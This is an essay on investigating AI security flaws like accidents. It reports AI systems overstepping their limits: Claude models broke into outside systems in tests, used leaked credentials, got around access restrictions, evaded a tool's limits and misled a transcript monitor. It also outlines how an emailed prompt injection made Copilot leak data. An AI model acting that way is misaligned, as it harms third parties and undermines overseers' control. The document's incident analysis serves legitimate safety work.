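The allow-list's history after June 2025 would also help. A record that someone had examined the Bing entry and wrongly judged it safe would suggest a need for better tests. If nobody had examined it, probably no one was responsible for doing so. Records from after SearchLeak would show whether Microsoft's engineers had considered other attacks that could use Bing as a relay, or only the attack chain that Varonis had sent them.

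Microsoft could check whether Copilot is getting safer by giving testers of similar skill the same budget every six months and measuring how long they take to get data out. If the time grew, the product would be improving even while the number of CVEs rose. The testers would have to keep using the same tools, because better AI agents would make a safer product look worse. Microsoft could also track the share of leaks that its staff find before outsiders do. The May credits provide a first, very small sample of this.

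None of this would isolate the effect of an investigation report. To do that, researchers would have to compare companies that had carried out an investigator's recommendations with companies that had not. The companies would need to have similar assistants, all tested equally thoroughly. This comparison is not possible yet, because no known safety investigation has examined a leak of this kind.

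## What stands in the way of investigating attacks like accidents?

Even if Microsoft had been willing to share its files on EchoLeak, an investigator would have faced legal and practical obstacles, and some people would have doubted that a safety investigation should cover an attack. The closest US equivalent of an accident investigation board for software had also lost all its members in January 2025, the month Aim found the flaw.

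### The attacker is to blame

Knowing who stole data and why does not explain why the safeguards failed. In the Exchange Online case, knowing that Storm-0558 had forged the tokens did not explain why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. But because data theft is deliberate, it seems to be a matter for the police.

Aviation investigators have investigated deliberate acts too. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Prosecutors examined criminal responsibility, and France's accident investigators also ran a safety investigation. They asked how a man with a serious mental illness had kept flying, and found that none of the doctors who treated him had told the aviation authorities. They also looked at the cockpit door, which airlines had strengthened after September 2001 to keep attackers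 out.

US law gives the FBI priority when the attorney general decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, though the NTSB may continue its own work. An investigator of a cyberattack might likewise have to wait for evidence held by the police. This would not have delayed an investigation of EchoLeak, because the only people known to have carried out the attack are the researchers who reported it.

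A more serious difficulty is that attackers adapt. A confusing taxiway misleads pilots at a fairly steady rate until someone changes it, so past frequencies are a reasonable guide to the future. An attacker can simply try again, which is Willison's objection to classifiers. Suppose one stops 95 per cent of malicious emails, and an attacker sends *n* different ones:

Chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

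If each email has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 per cent for 14 emails and 92 per cent for 50. This assumes that the attempts are independent. The chance would be lower for an attacker who sent near-copies of one email and higher for one who learned from each failure.

Safeguards in series also give less protection against an attacker than against accidents. If three barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But that figure assumes the barriers fail by chance, and Aim's researchers looked for ways past the classifier, the link filter and the allow-list.

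The absence of known thefts through Copilot is therefore a poor guide to whether any will happen next year, and a recommendation that closes one route becomes less useful once attackers find another. An investigator can allow for this by asking what an attacker could do next and by having testers try to defeat each proposed fix. Findings about Microsoft's organisation would stay useful for longer, because if nobody was responsible for the allow-list, that would be a weakness whichever relay the next attacker chose.

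### Detail helps attackers

A report detailed enough for engineers to learn from can also help attackers. How much harm it does depends partly on whether the attack still works. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, so details of that flaw stayed dangerous. Microsoft fixed Copilot for all customers at once, and the attack no longer worked by the time Aim published its account.

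However, other products, or other parts of the same product, may share the flaw. SearchLeak used a domain on the allow-list that Aim had published a year earlier. Varonis may not have needed Aim's copy of the list, but published details can still help attackers after the vendor has blocked the original attack.

Secrecy also works better for a hosted service than for installed software. BoundaryX may have found the Log4j flaw by studying Apache's public fix, but outsiders cannot read the changes Microsoft makes on its own servers. A detailed report on Copilot would therefore reveal more that attackers could not easily learn elsewhere.

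But an engineer at another company cannot check for a weakness that nobody has described. Secrecy probably also delays attackers less than it used to, because researchers can now direct AI agents to search for flaws, as Cato's did, and attackers can do the same. Much of what an investigation would add to Aim's article, such as who approved the allow-list or why the repair took until May, is of little use to an attacker.

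The investigator could release the more sensitive technical findings in stages. Makers of similar assistants would receive them privately and have a fixed period to check their own products. The public report would then explain what each step of the attack did, without giving the wording of the email or the notation that got past the filter.

Accident investigators already keep some evidence from the public. Title 49 of the U.S. Code generally bars people who sue after a crash from obtaining the cockpit recording. A judge may make an exception if they could not get a fair trial without it, but must then restrict the recording to that case. The NTSB can still use the recording when it makes recommendations. When investigators withhold evidence, readers must trust them about the part they cannot see.

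### Lawyers advise against written findings

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. Two protections limit discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with consultants the lawyer relies on. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. After a breach, companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the technical investigators, hoping that both protections will cover the findings.

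Courts do not always accept this. In a 2020 case over a breach at the bank Capital One, the court ruled that the investigators' report was open to discovery. The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in January 2021, according to Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*. The article calls on Congress to create a new privilege for breach investigations.

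In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how lawyers respond to this uncertainty. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 breach lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer said about 75 per cent of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at least 75 per cent now did not. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5 per cent of cases, explaining that such a report would have to record every mistake.

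Lawyers also shape the reports that do get written. One lawyer's guidelines ruled out adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator described two or three days of argument about whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers were particularly against putting recommendations in writing. One explained that if a client carries out three of nine recommended measures, and one of the other six would have stopped the next breach, the list becomes evidence against the client.

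Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures, from which others could learn the most, are the least likely to be written up.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) used the same interviews to study the effect on learning. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a technical report in less than 5 per cent of claims, which makes it hard for the insurer to learn which security measures work. Investigators said IT managers need written findings to get funding for improvements. Most of the lawyers said clients were no less likely to act on spoken advice, and some added that written recommendations are often generic or a sales pitch for the investigator's other products.

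The interviews cannot settle that disagreement, because both professions had an interest in the answer. They also cannot show how common each practice is across the industry. But *Cyber Incident Response*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, still suggests that companies consider hiring investigators through a lawyer.

This may not apply to EchoLeak. The study covers companies that brought in outsiders after a breach, and the researchers did not interview companies' own general counsels. Microsoft has its own security staff, although it claimed privilege when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about correcting its blog post. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the only time to order a full report is when the incident affected nobody, because then there is no risk of anyone else seeing the report. If Microsoft's lawyers think the same way, a frank internal report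 on EchoLeak may well exist.

Contracts can overcome some of the reluctance. Companies that handle payment cards have to let a certified investigator examine a breach of card data and share the report with the card industry's council. Large customers could ask for similar terms when they buy an AI assistant, though few have the bargaining power to get them from Microsoft.

US transport law deals with the fear of lawsuits in another way. The U.S. Code bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages over the accident. The ban does not cover individual investigators' factual reports, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.835.2 Definitions*. A family suing an airline can therefore use the facts the NTSB collected, but needs its own expert to argue what caused the crash.

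Privilege protects a company only while the document stays confidential, so other companies cannot learn from it. The NTSB rule lets everyone read the report and restricts only its use in court. But that restriction applies to suits for damages, not to criminal charges or a regulator's fines, and a plaintiff's lawyer can still read the report for leads. The rule also covers only the NTSB's report, not the airline's own. A similar law for software would help an official investigator of EchoLeak, but it would not protect a report Microsoft wrote itself.

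Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that would cover a company's response to an incident whether or not a lawyer was involved. The company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. In return, it would have to disclose a standard set of facts about the breach. Woods and colleagues warn that stronger confidentiality alone would make it harder for consumers and shareholders to win damages from careless companies, which is a good reason to require disclosure. The proposal might not cover EchoLeak, because it excludes security work done before an incident. If no attacker ever used the flaw, a court could decide that Microsoft's repair was such work.

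### Nobody has the mandate

The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews between February 2022, when its first members took their seats, and January 2025. They covered Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the Exchange Online intrusion. Hanson (2026) explains in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the Board could not choose its own cases. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA could assign one.

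People were arguing about the design of the Cyber Safety Review Board while it was still operating. A Senate committee held a hearing on its record and open questions in January 2024, and the next month DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) discussed how the Board should select incidents and where in government it belonged. The Board still lacked the subpoena power it had requested.

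Its independence was also in dispute. Government officials served on it with executives from private companies, which CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* calls "a unique and valuable collaboration". Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in 2025 that nothing prevented conflicts of interest, and asked for a review of the Board's structure before anyone appointed new members. His concern was reasonable, since an executive might have to judge a competitor or a customer.

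In January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including its AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" in a memo. The Cyber Safety Review Board was partway through a review of Salt Typhoon, the Chinese-linked hacking of US telephone networks, and never finished it. Four senators asked the department to re-establish the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2025, but it still had no members in November 2026.

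Without a board, companies investigate themselves, and they sometimes do it fairly well. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service failed worldwide for most of a day. According to Hanson's summary of the preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the failure to a hidden defect in a July server fix, a surge of traffic, and the unrelated loss of nearly 14 per cent of capacity. Microsoft also explained that its load tests had missed the defect partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. The report therefore listed contributing factors, including a failed safeguard and why it failed, and Microsoft published it within the month.

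Microsoft has published nothing about EchoLeak comparable to its report on the email outage. Customers had noticed the outage and wanted an explanation, and describing a traffic surge gives attackers little help. The report shows that Microsoft can write this way about its own service, but nobody outside the company can check such an account against its files. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) accepts that the explanations for that month's outages at Microsoft and elsewhere may be accurate, but calls them self-serving and wants an independent body to investigate.

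Members of Congress have proposed two successors to the Board. In November 2026 Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed the other bill. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers and forensic experts, but it would not assign legal fault or liability. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

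Markey's version addresses the two main criticisms of the old Board. But a subpoena would not normally have overcome Microsoft's claim of privilege over the blog post, and BoundaryX, the Chinese company that ignored the Board's questions, could probably have ignored a subpoena too. Compelling witnesses to testify could also make them more guarded, which is one reason to combine subpoena power with a rule that keeps the final report out of damages suits.

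### Is a near miss worth the cost?

Investigators' time is scarce, and EchoLeak has no known victim. Under Annex 13, the need to investigate an incident depends on how close it came to an accident. The annex defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, differing from an accident only in its result. States must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kilograms. Under the annex's guidance, whether an incident is serious depends on whether it could credibly have become an accident and how many defences were left.

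For less serious events, aviation relies on reports from the people involved. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can write confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Most of these reports never lead to an investigation.

EchoLeak does not clearly belong to either group. In aviation, a serious incident happens to a real flight, such as when two airliners pass too close together. As far as anyone knows, no attacker ever sent a Copilot customer an email like Aim's. Strictly speaking, EchoLeak is more like a crack that a mechanic finds in a wing. An airline would report the crack to the manufacturer and regulator as a defect, and the manufacturer might then issue a notice much like a security advisory.

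The comparison with a crack understates the danger, however, because an attacker can exploit a security flaw deliberately. Before Microsoft fixed this one, anyone who discovered it could have tried it by email on as many companies as they liked. A threshold for security flaws should therefore be based on what an attacker could have done, even if no attack is known.

One possible threshold has three conditions:

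1. Someone has demonstrated the whole attack on the live product, and the vendor has confirmed the flaw.
2. No remaining safeguard would reliably have prevented a serious loss while the victim worked normally.
3. The vendor had already repaired a similar leak in the same product.

The third condition limits the number of cases. It also selects flaws where an investigator is likely to find something an advisory leaves out, because an earlier repair was incomplete or did not last.

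EchoLeak meets all three conditions of the test. Aim says it carried out the whole attack, and Microsoft confirmed the flaw, though not each step of the attack. The attack got past the classifier, the link filter and the allow-list, and the user only had to ask an ordinary question for it to work. Microsoft had fixed Rehberger's Copilot leak the year before. Without that earlier leak, EchoLeak would have failed the test, and an advisory and Aim's article might have been a proportionate response.

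| Threshold | What it requires | Does EchoLeak meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | A victim | No, on the public evidence |
| Serious incident in aviation | An actual event that nearly became an accident | No, on a strict reading |
| The old Board's "significant cyber incident" | Actual or imminent danger to systems, with likely harm to national security, the economy or public confidence | Doubtful |
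| Markey's bill | A hack led by AI agents against federal systems or critical infrastructure, or one "narrowly averted" | Probably not, because a person would have led the attack |
| The three conditions above | A demonstrated attack, no reliable safeguard left, and an earlier similar leak | Yes |

Markey's board could also examine systemic vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and EchoLeak might qualify that way.

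The three ReLeak routes would probably also meet the proposed threshold. SearchLeak is borderline because the victim had to click a link, though the link led to a genuine Microsoft address. Nobody outside Microsoft can apply the threshold to the three flaws of May 2026, because the notices do not describe the attacks.

Copilot alone would therefore have produced at least two cases in 18 months, while the old Board finished about one review a year. A full inquiry into each would be too expensive. Meeting the threshold could instead trigger a small inquiry, in which two or three investigators would ask Microsoft the questions about the threat model, the release, the allow-list, the classifier and the log searches. Almost all the evidence is at one company, and there is no wreckage to recover. The investigators would widen the inquiry only if the answers showed a problem that other vendors were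 likely to share.

It would be cheaper still to wait for a victim, but an employee whose data leaked in this way would probably not have noticed.

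## Can one process produce both kinds of report?

An advisory lets readers compare one flaw with thousands of others, while an investigation explains a single event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly distinguishes between finding the causes of one AI incident and finding patterns across many. It also warns that collecting incident data does not by itself reduce risk. Several proposals and a series of reports by one AI company suggest how the same evidence could serve both purposes.

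### The Belfer Center's plan

The idea dates back to at least 1991, when the US National Research Council recommended a repository of data on security failures and mentioned the NTSB. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) points out that part of this now exists, because the CVE system and the NVD hold information about vulnerabilities. As of 2021, though, nobody had built the part that would investigate failures.

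Their report came out of a workshop of more than 70 experts that Harvard's Belfer Center ran in spring 2021. They asked Congress and the Biden administration for a set of organisations, rather than a single body, that would learn "at different scales and speeds". A board like the NTSB would investigate incidents in depth, a Bureau of Cyber Statistics would collect figures, and a separate system would take reports of near misses.

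*Learning from Cyber Incidents* argues that the board had to be independent, because even a company that reveals more than the law requires still decides how the incident is described. The board would probably need subpoena power. It should separate finding facts from finding fault, state openly when a security product failed, and publish as much as it safely can. The report also recommends listing contributing factors instead of a single root cause, since failures in well-defended systems rarely have only one. EchoLeak fits that description, as Aim had to get past three barriers.

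*Learning from Cyber Incidents* includes a minor complaint that reliable accounts of incidents often vanish when web links stop working. The EchoLeak CVE record still links to Aim's old address, and that link could easily stop working too.

Shostack recalls that President Biden issued the order creating the Cyber Safety Review Board while the team was still writing the report. The Board never got the subpoena power that, according to the report, it would need, and it now has no members. In June 2022, two of the three authors and a colleague published a follow-up on how to set up a "major cyber incident investigations board". In *Lesson-learning workstream*, Shostack says they chose that name to avoid confusion with the existing board. Senator Markey's bill, if Congress passes it, would provide subpoena power and separate investigations from the question of legal fault.

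The near-miss proposal fits EchoLeak less well than it seems to. Knake and colleagues expect companies to find near misses easier to discuss because at least one control worked, but in Aim's attack every barrier failed. As far as anyone knows, customers escaped harm because the people who found the flaw reported it. A system that relied on companies noticing their own successful defences would therefore have missed EchoLeak.

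### A form for the finder

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) starts with outside researchers like Aim's. It proposes a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a central body that would pass each report to every developer whose product might share the flaw. All reports share the same core fields, and some kinds of flaw require extra ones, such as a working demonstration for a vulnerability. Here are the main fields, filled in for EchoLeak.

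| Field | Entry for EchoLeak | In the CVE record? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Aim Labs (established) | No |
| System and version | Microsoft 365 Copilot (established); version unknown | Product only |
| When the flaw appeared | Found in January 2025 (stated by Aim) | No |
| Description | An outsider's email could make Copilot send out private data (stated by Aim; Microsoft confirms the flaw in outline) | In part, without the email |
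| Severity | 9.3 (Microsoft's rating, established) | Yes |
| Prevalence | Unknown | No |
| Who could suffer | Copilot users and their employers (stated by Aim) | No |
| Demonstration | Aim's own attack (stated by Aim) | No |

The most useful addition to the form is prevalence, or how often the attack works. Ordinary software usually fails the same way each time, but a language model may follow a planted instruction in one conversation and not in the next. Aim published no success rate, and a form with a field for one would at least have made the omission obvious.

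Unlike the advisory, the central body would address the possibility that other products share the weakness. Other developers could have tested their own assistants if they had received a private copy of the report.

However, finders can only report what they can observe, so no form would have helped Aim explain why Microsoft built the link filter the way it did.

### A form for the developer

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the evidence that only the developer has into a part to include in every incident report and a more sensitive part to keep for investigators. This division is promising for anyone who wants both an advisory and an investigation, because the company could preserve its logs without publishing them.

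| Evidence | In every report | Kept for investigators | Public for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Full inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times | None from Microsoft; Aim describes the attack |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, run settings | Change logs, training and test records, access to the system for replaying the event | The model was GPT-4 (stated by Aim); exact version and settings unknown |
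| Tools | What each tool is, what it can do and what data it reaches | Each request, what came back, and any errors | Copilot could fetch emails, chats and documents (established); the requests are unknown |

The CVE record contains almost none of this. Even the exact version would have helped. Microsoft could have given customers a dated build number, but the record has only a dash.

The framework might still have missed the last step of EchoLeak. It covers the tools an AI agent uses, but the employee's browser, not Copilot's model, called the Teams preview service while displaying the answer. Someone who filled in the form by listing Copilot's tools could have left out the service through which the data leaked.

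The framework is also weak on organisational causes. It borrows from an aviation classification whose levels include organisational influences and poor supervision, but its own list of system factors covers training data, feedback, learning methods, prompts and the code around the model. It has no obvious place to record that nobody was responsible for the allow-list, if that was the case, or that the repair took four months.

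The framework also recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation begins. It cites a 30-day default at the AI company Anthropic. It is unknown how long Microsoft kept Copilot's logs. If it kept them for 30 days, log evidence of any attack before December 2024 would already have been deleted when Aim reported the flaw in January 2025.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own incidents

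Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closer than most companies to writing both kinds of report about the same events. In those events, Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, with no outside attacker involved.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July as a quick notice of three break-ins. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Forty-one days after the notice, Anthropic published a far longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth break-in.

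In each test, Claude had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions falsely stated that it had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it could attack. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

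Anthropic names the configuration error as the immediate cause, but spends most of the assessment on why Claude carried on. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model explained away signs that it was on the real internet. To test this, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

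The researchers also replayed the incident with a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Being able to replay an incident is an advantage of investigating software, since accident investigators can't put the same crew back in the same cockpit. Microsoft could replay Aim's email on the old version of Copilot, if it still has it, with and without markers around the outside text. That would help show why the model obeyed the email.

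Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now considers removing the exercises a mistake. Investigators using CAST look for this kind of organisational explanation.

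Anthropic also found that its pre-release checks had never included a test that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

The corrective actions include new tests, more training of the kind Anthropic had dropped, and requirements for outside partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the two incident reports, covers the security measures, including a monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and few recommendations in accident reports come with a test like that. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic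 removed the reasoning.

Anthropic also reports what it has not fixed. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic cautions that the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Still, a customer learns much more from these figures than from the words "fully mitigated".

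### Why the second report was necessary

In July Anthropic thought that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed. The change affects the remedy, because if Claude had only made an honest mistake, properly isolating the test network might have seemed enough.

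The search for other incidents also needed a second attempt. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. It found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Readers can judge this result because Anthropic disclosed the size of the search and how the first one failed. Microsoft has given no such figures to support its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers.

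The day after publication, Anthropic corrected two facts and added a note explaining the changes. It had first reported that an internal research model entered several systems, and one of the corrections changed this to one system. The original notice was useful as a warning, but someone who read only that version would have had the wrong explanation and known about only some of the incidents.

### A shorter report on smaller incidents

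Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups less serious events into four types: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* that in one of these cases Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder, and that nobody noticed for two months. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is a blunt measure, but it does not depend on the model behaving well.

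Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified the US government agencies affected and judged the real-world impact minimal. The report falls between an advisory and an investigation. Its categories would let someone count similar events later, but outsiders have to accept the company's judgement of how serious each event was.

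### What self-investigation leaves out

The September assessment mainly covers Claude's behaviour and leaves most of the infrastructure to the earlier posts, so it explains the model's reasoning in much more detail than the misunderstanding between two organisations that left the connection open. Its account of the training decision includes the evidence staff had, but not who decided or whether a release date was close, both of which an outside investigator would have asked about.

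Anthropic also used its own product, Claude, to search the transcripts for misconduct by Claude, and used language models to grade many of the experiments. The company says it could not check all of their outputs by hand. There may be no alternative at this scale, but Mythos 5's reasoning had already persuaded a monitor, so someone else should repeat at least part of the search.

Anthropic was not required to show a draft to its testing partner or to the organisations that Claude had attacked. Annex 13 would have required a similar step after an air accident.

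METR's involvement partly addresses this. It agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. An airline has no say in how long the NTSB investigates. In October Anthropic also gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that this raises questions about independence. But without access, outsiders would have had to rely on evidence Anthropic chose, which is a worse problem. Preparing files for METR had already turned up an incident that Anthropic's own search had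 missed.

Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it. Microsoft would find it harder to do the same for EchoLeak, because a complete record would include the wording of Aim's email, which attackers could adapt.

### What European law requires

People can use public databases to compare incidents across companies, but the databases lack the logs, which companies hold and rarely share. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* concludes that governments are best placed to obtain the logs and compare incidents across companies, because they can make reporting compulsory. The European Union has two relevant laws, but neither would clearly have covered EchoLeak.

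Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, about seven weeks after Microsoft published the EchoLeak advisory. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A draft of the accompanying code of practice called for reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which is close to what a safety investigation provides.

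EchoLeak would probably not have qualified even under today's rules. A leak of personal data might breach fundamental rights, but there is no known leak. The reporting duty also falls on the model's provider, which Aim says was OpenAI, although much of what failed was Microsoft's software. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An office assistant would not normally count as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems.

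The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

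EchoLeak would not have triggered this duty without evidence of a real attack. Lawyers could also argue about whether Copilot is part of a product or a separate online service, since the Act mostly leaves out separate services. Microsoft could have reported the flaw voluntarily, because the Act allows this for vulnerabilities and near misses, but the report would have gone to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and engineers at other companies would not have been able to read it.

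The regulators' three deadlines do establish the useful principle that a company can report what little it knows on the first day but must report again when it knows more.

### A two-stage report on EchoLeak

The same principle could work in public. The two documents below are reconstructions, and Microsoft has published neither. The first would have appeared on 11 June 2025 in place of the actual advisory.

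| First report, 11 June 2025 | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | Established |
| What could happen | Text in an outsider's email could make Copilot send out private data from the user's conversation | Stated by Aim; Microsoft confirms the flaw in outline |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a question related to the email, without having to open it | Stated by Aim |
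| Period of exposure | Start unknown; ended in May 2025 | End stated by Aim |
| Severity | 9.3, with the vector | Established as Microsoft's rating |
| Known attacks | None; which logs Microsoft searched, and for what period, is unknown | Stated by Microsoft |
| Customer action | Nothing to install; how to search for traces of an attack is unknown | Stated by Microsoft |
| Credit | Aim Labs and Arantes of Microsoft; Arantes's role is unknown | Established |
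| Next report | 11 December 2025, under the same identifier | Proposed |

An administrator could still read this in a few minutes. Microsoft would have had to fill in the unknown entries before publishing, or state that it did not know either. Administrators would need the search method before the second report, because some customers would have begun deleting the relevant logs by then. Microsoft could give administrators the sensitive parts privately.

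The second report would explain the event, starting with findings based on what is now public. The last column lists what Microsoft would have to add.

| Second report, 11 December 2025 | Finding so far | Basis | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The email got past the classifier, the link filter and the allow-list | Stated by Aim, with some support from a Microsoft employee | Logs of the attack, replayed on the old version |
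| The model's behaviour | Why it obeyed the email | Unknown | Replays with the outside text marked and unmarked |
| Design | Who approved the Teams service for the allow-list, and why | Unknown | The list's history and interviews with its owners |
| Earlier leaks | Microsoft had repaired a similar Copilot leak in 2024 | Stated by Rehberger | The specification and tests for that repair |
| Repair | A first fix in April left further problems | Stated by Aim | The case log |
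| Harm | No customer was affected | Stated by Microsoft | The size of the search and any gaps in the logs |
| Recommendation | Check what every approved service does with an outside address | Proposed | The responsible team's reply and a completion date |
| Objections | Comments from Aim and Microsoft on the draft | Not applicable | Any points still in dispute |

The second report would need a permanent address. Microsoft would then add it to the references in the CVE record, as the CVE Program did with Aim's article in August 2025. Anyone who had saved the identifier in June could find the explanation in December, and programs that only sort flaws by severity could ignore the new reference. If the investigation changed a basic fact, such as the date when the exposure began, Microsoft would also correct the record and date the correction.

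Microsoft should write the security advisory, because it knows the state of its own servers and nobody else could publish as quickly. It could also assemble the facts for the investigation report. The analysis would be more credible if it came from outsiders who had at least the access that METR received and the right to finish without Microsoft's consent. Only flaws that met a threshold like the one proposed for EchoLeak would need an investigation report, so most CVE records would stay as short as they are now.

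Six months is an ambitious deadline for an inquiry like this, though Anthropic produced its longer account in six weeks. If Microsoft's engineers had received the recommendation about approved services on 11 December 2025, they would have had more than seven months to check Bing before Cato began reporting the ReLeak flaws.
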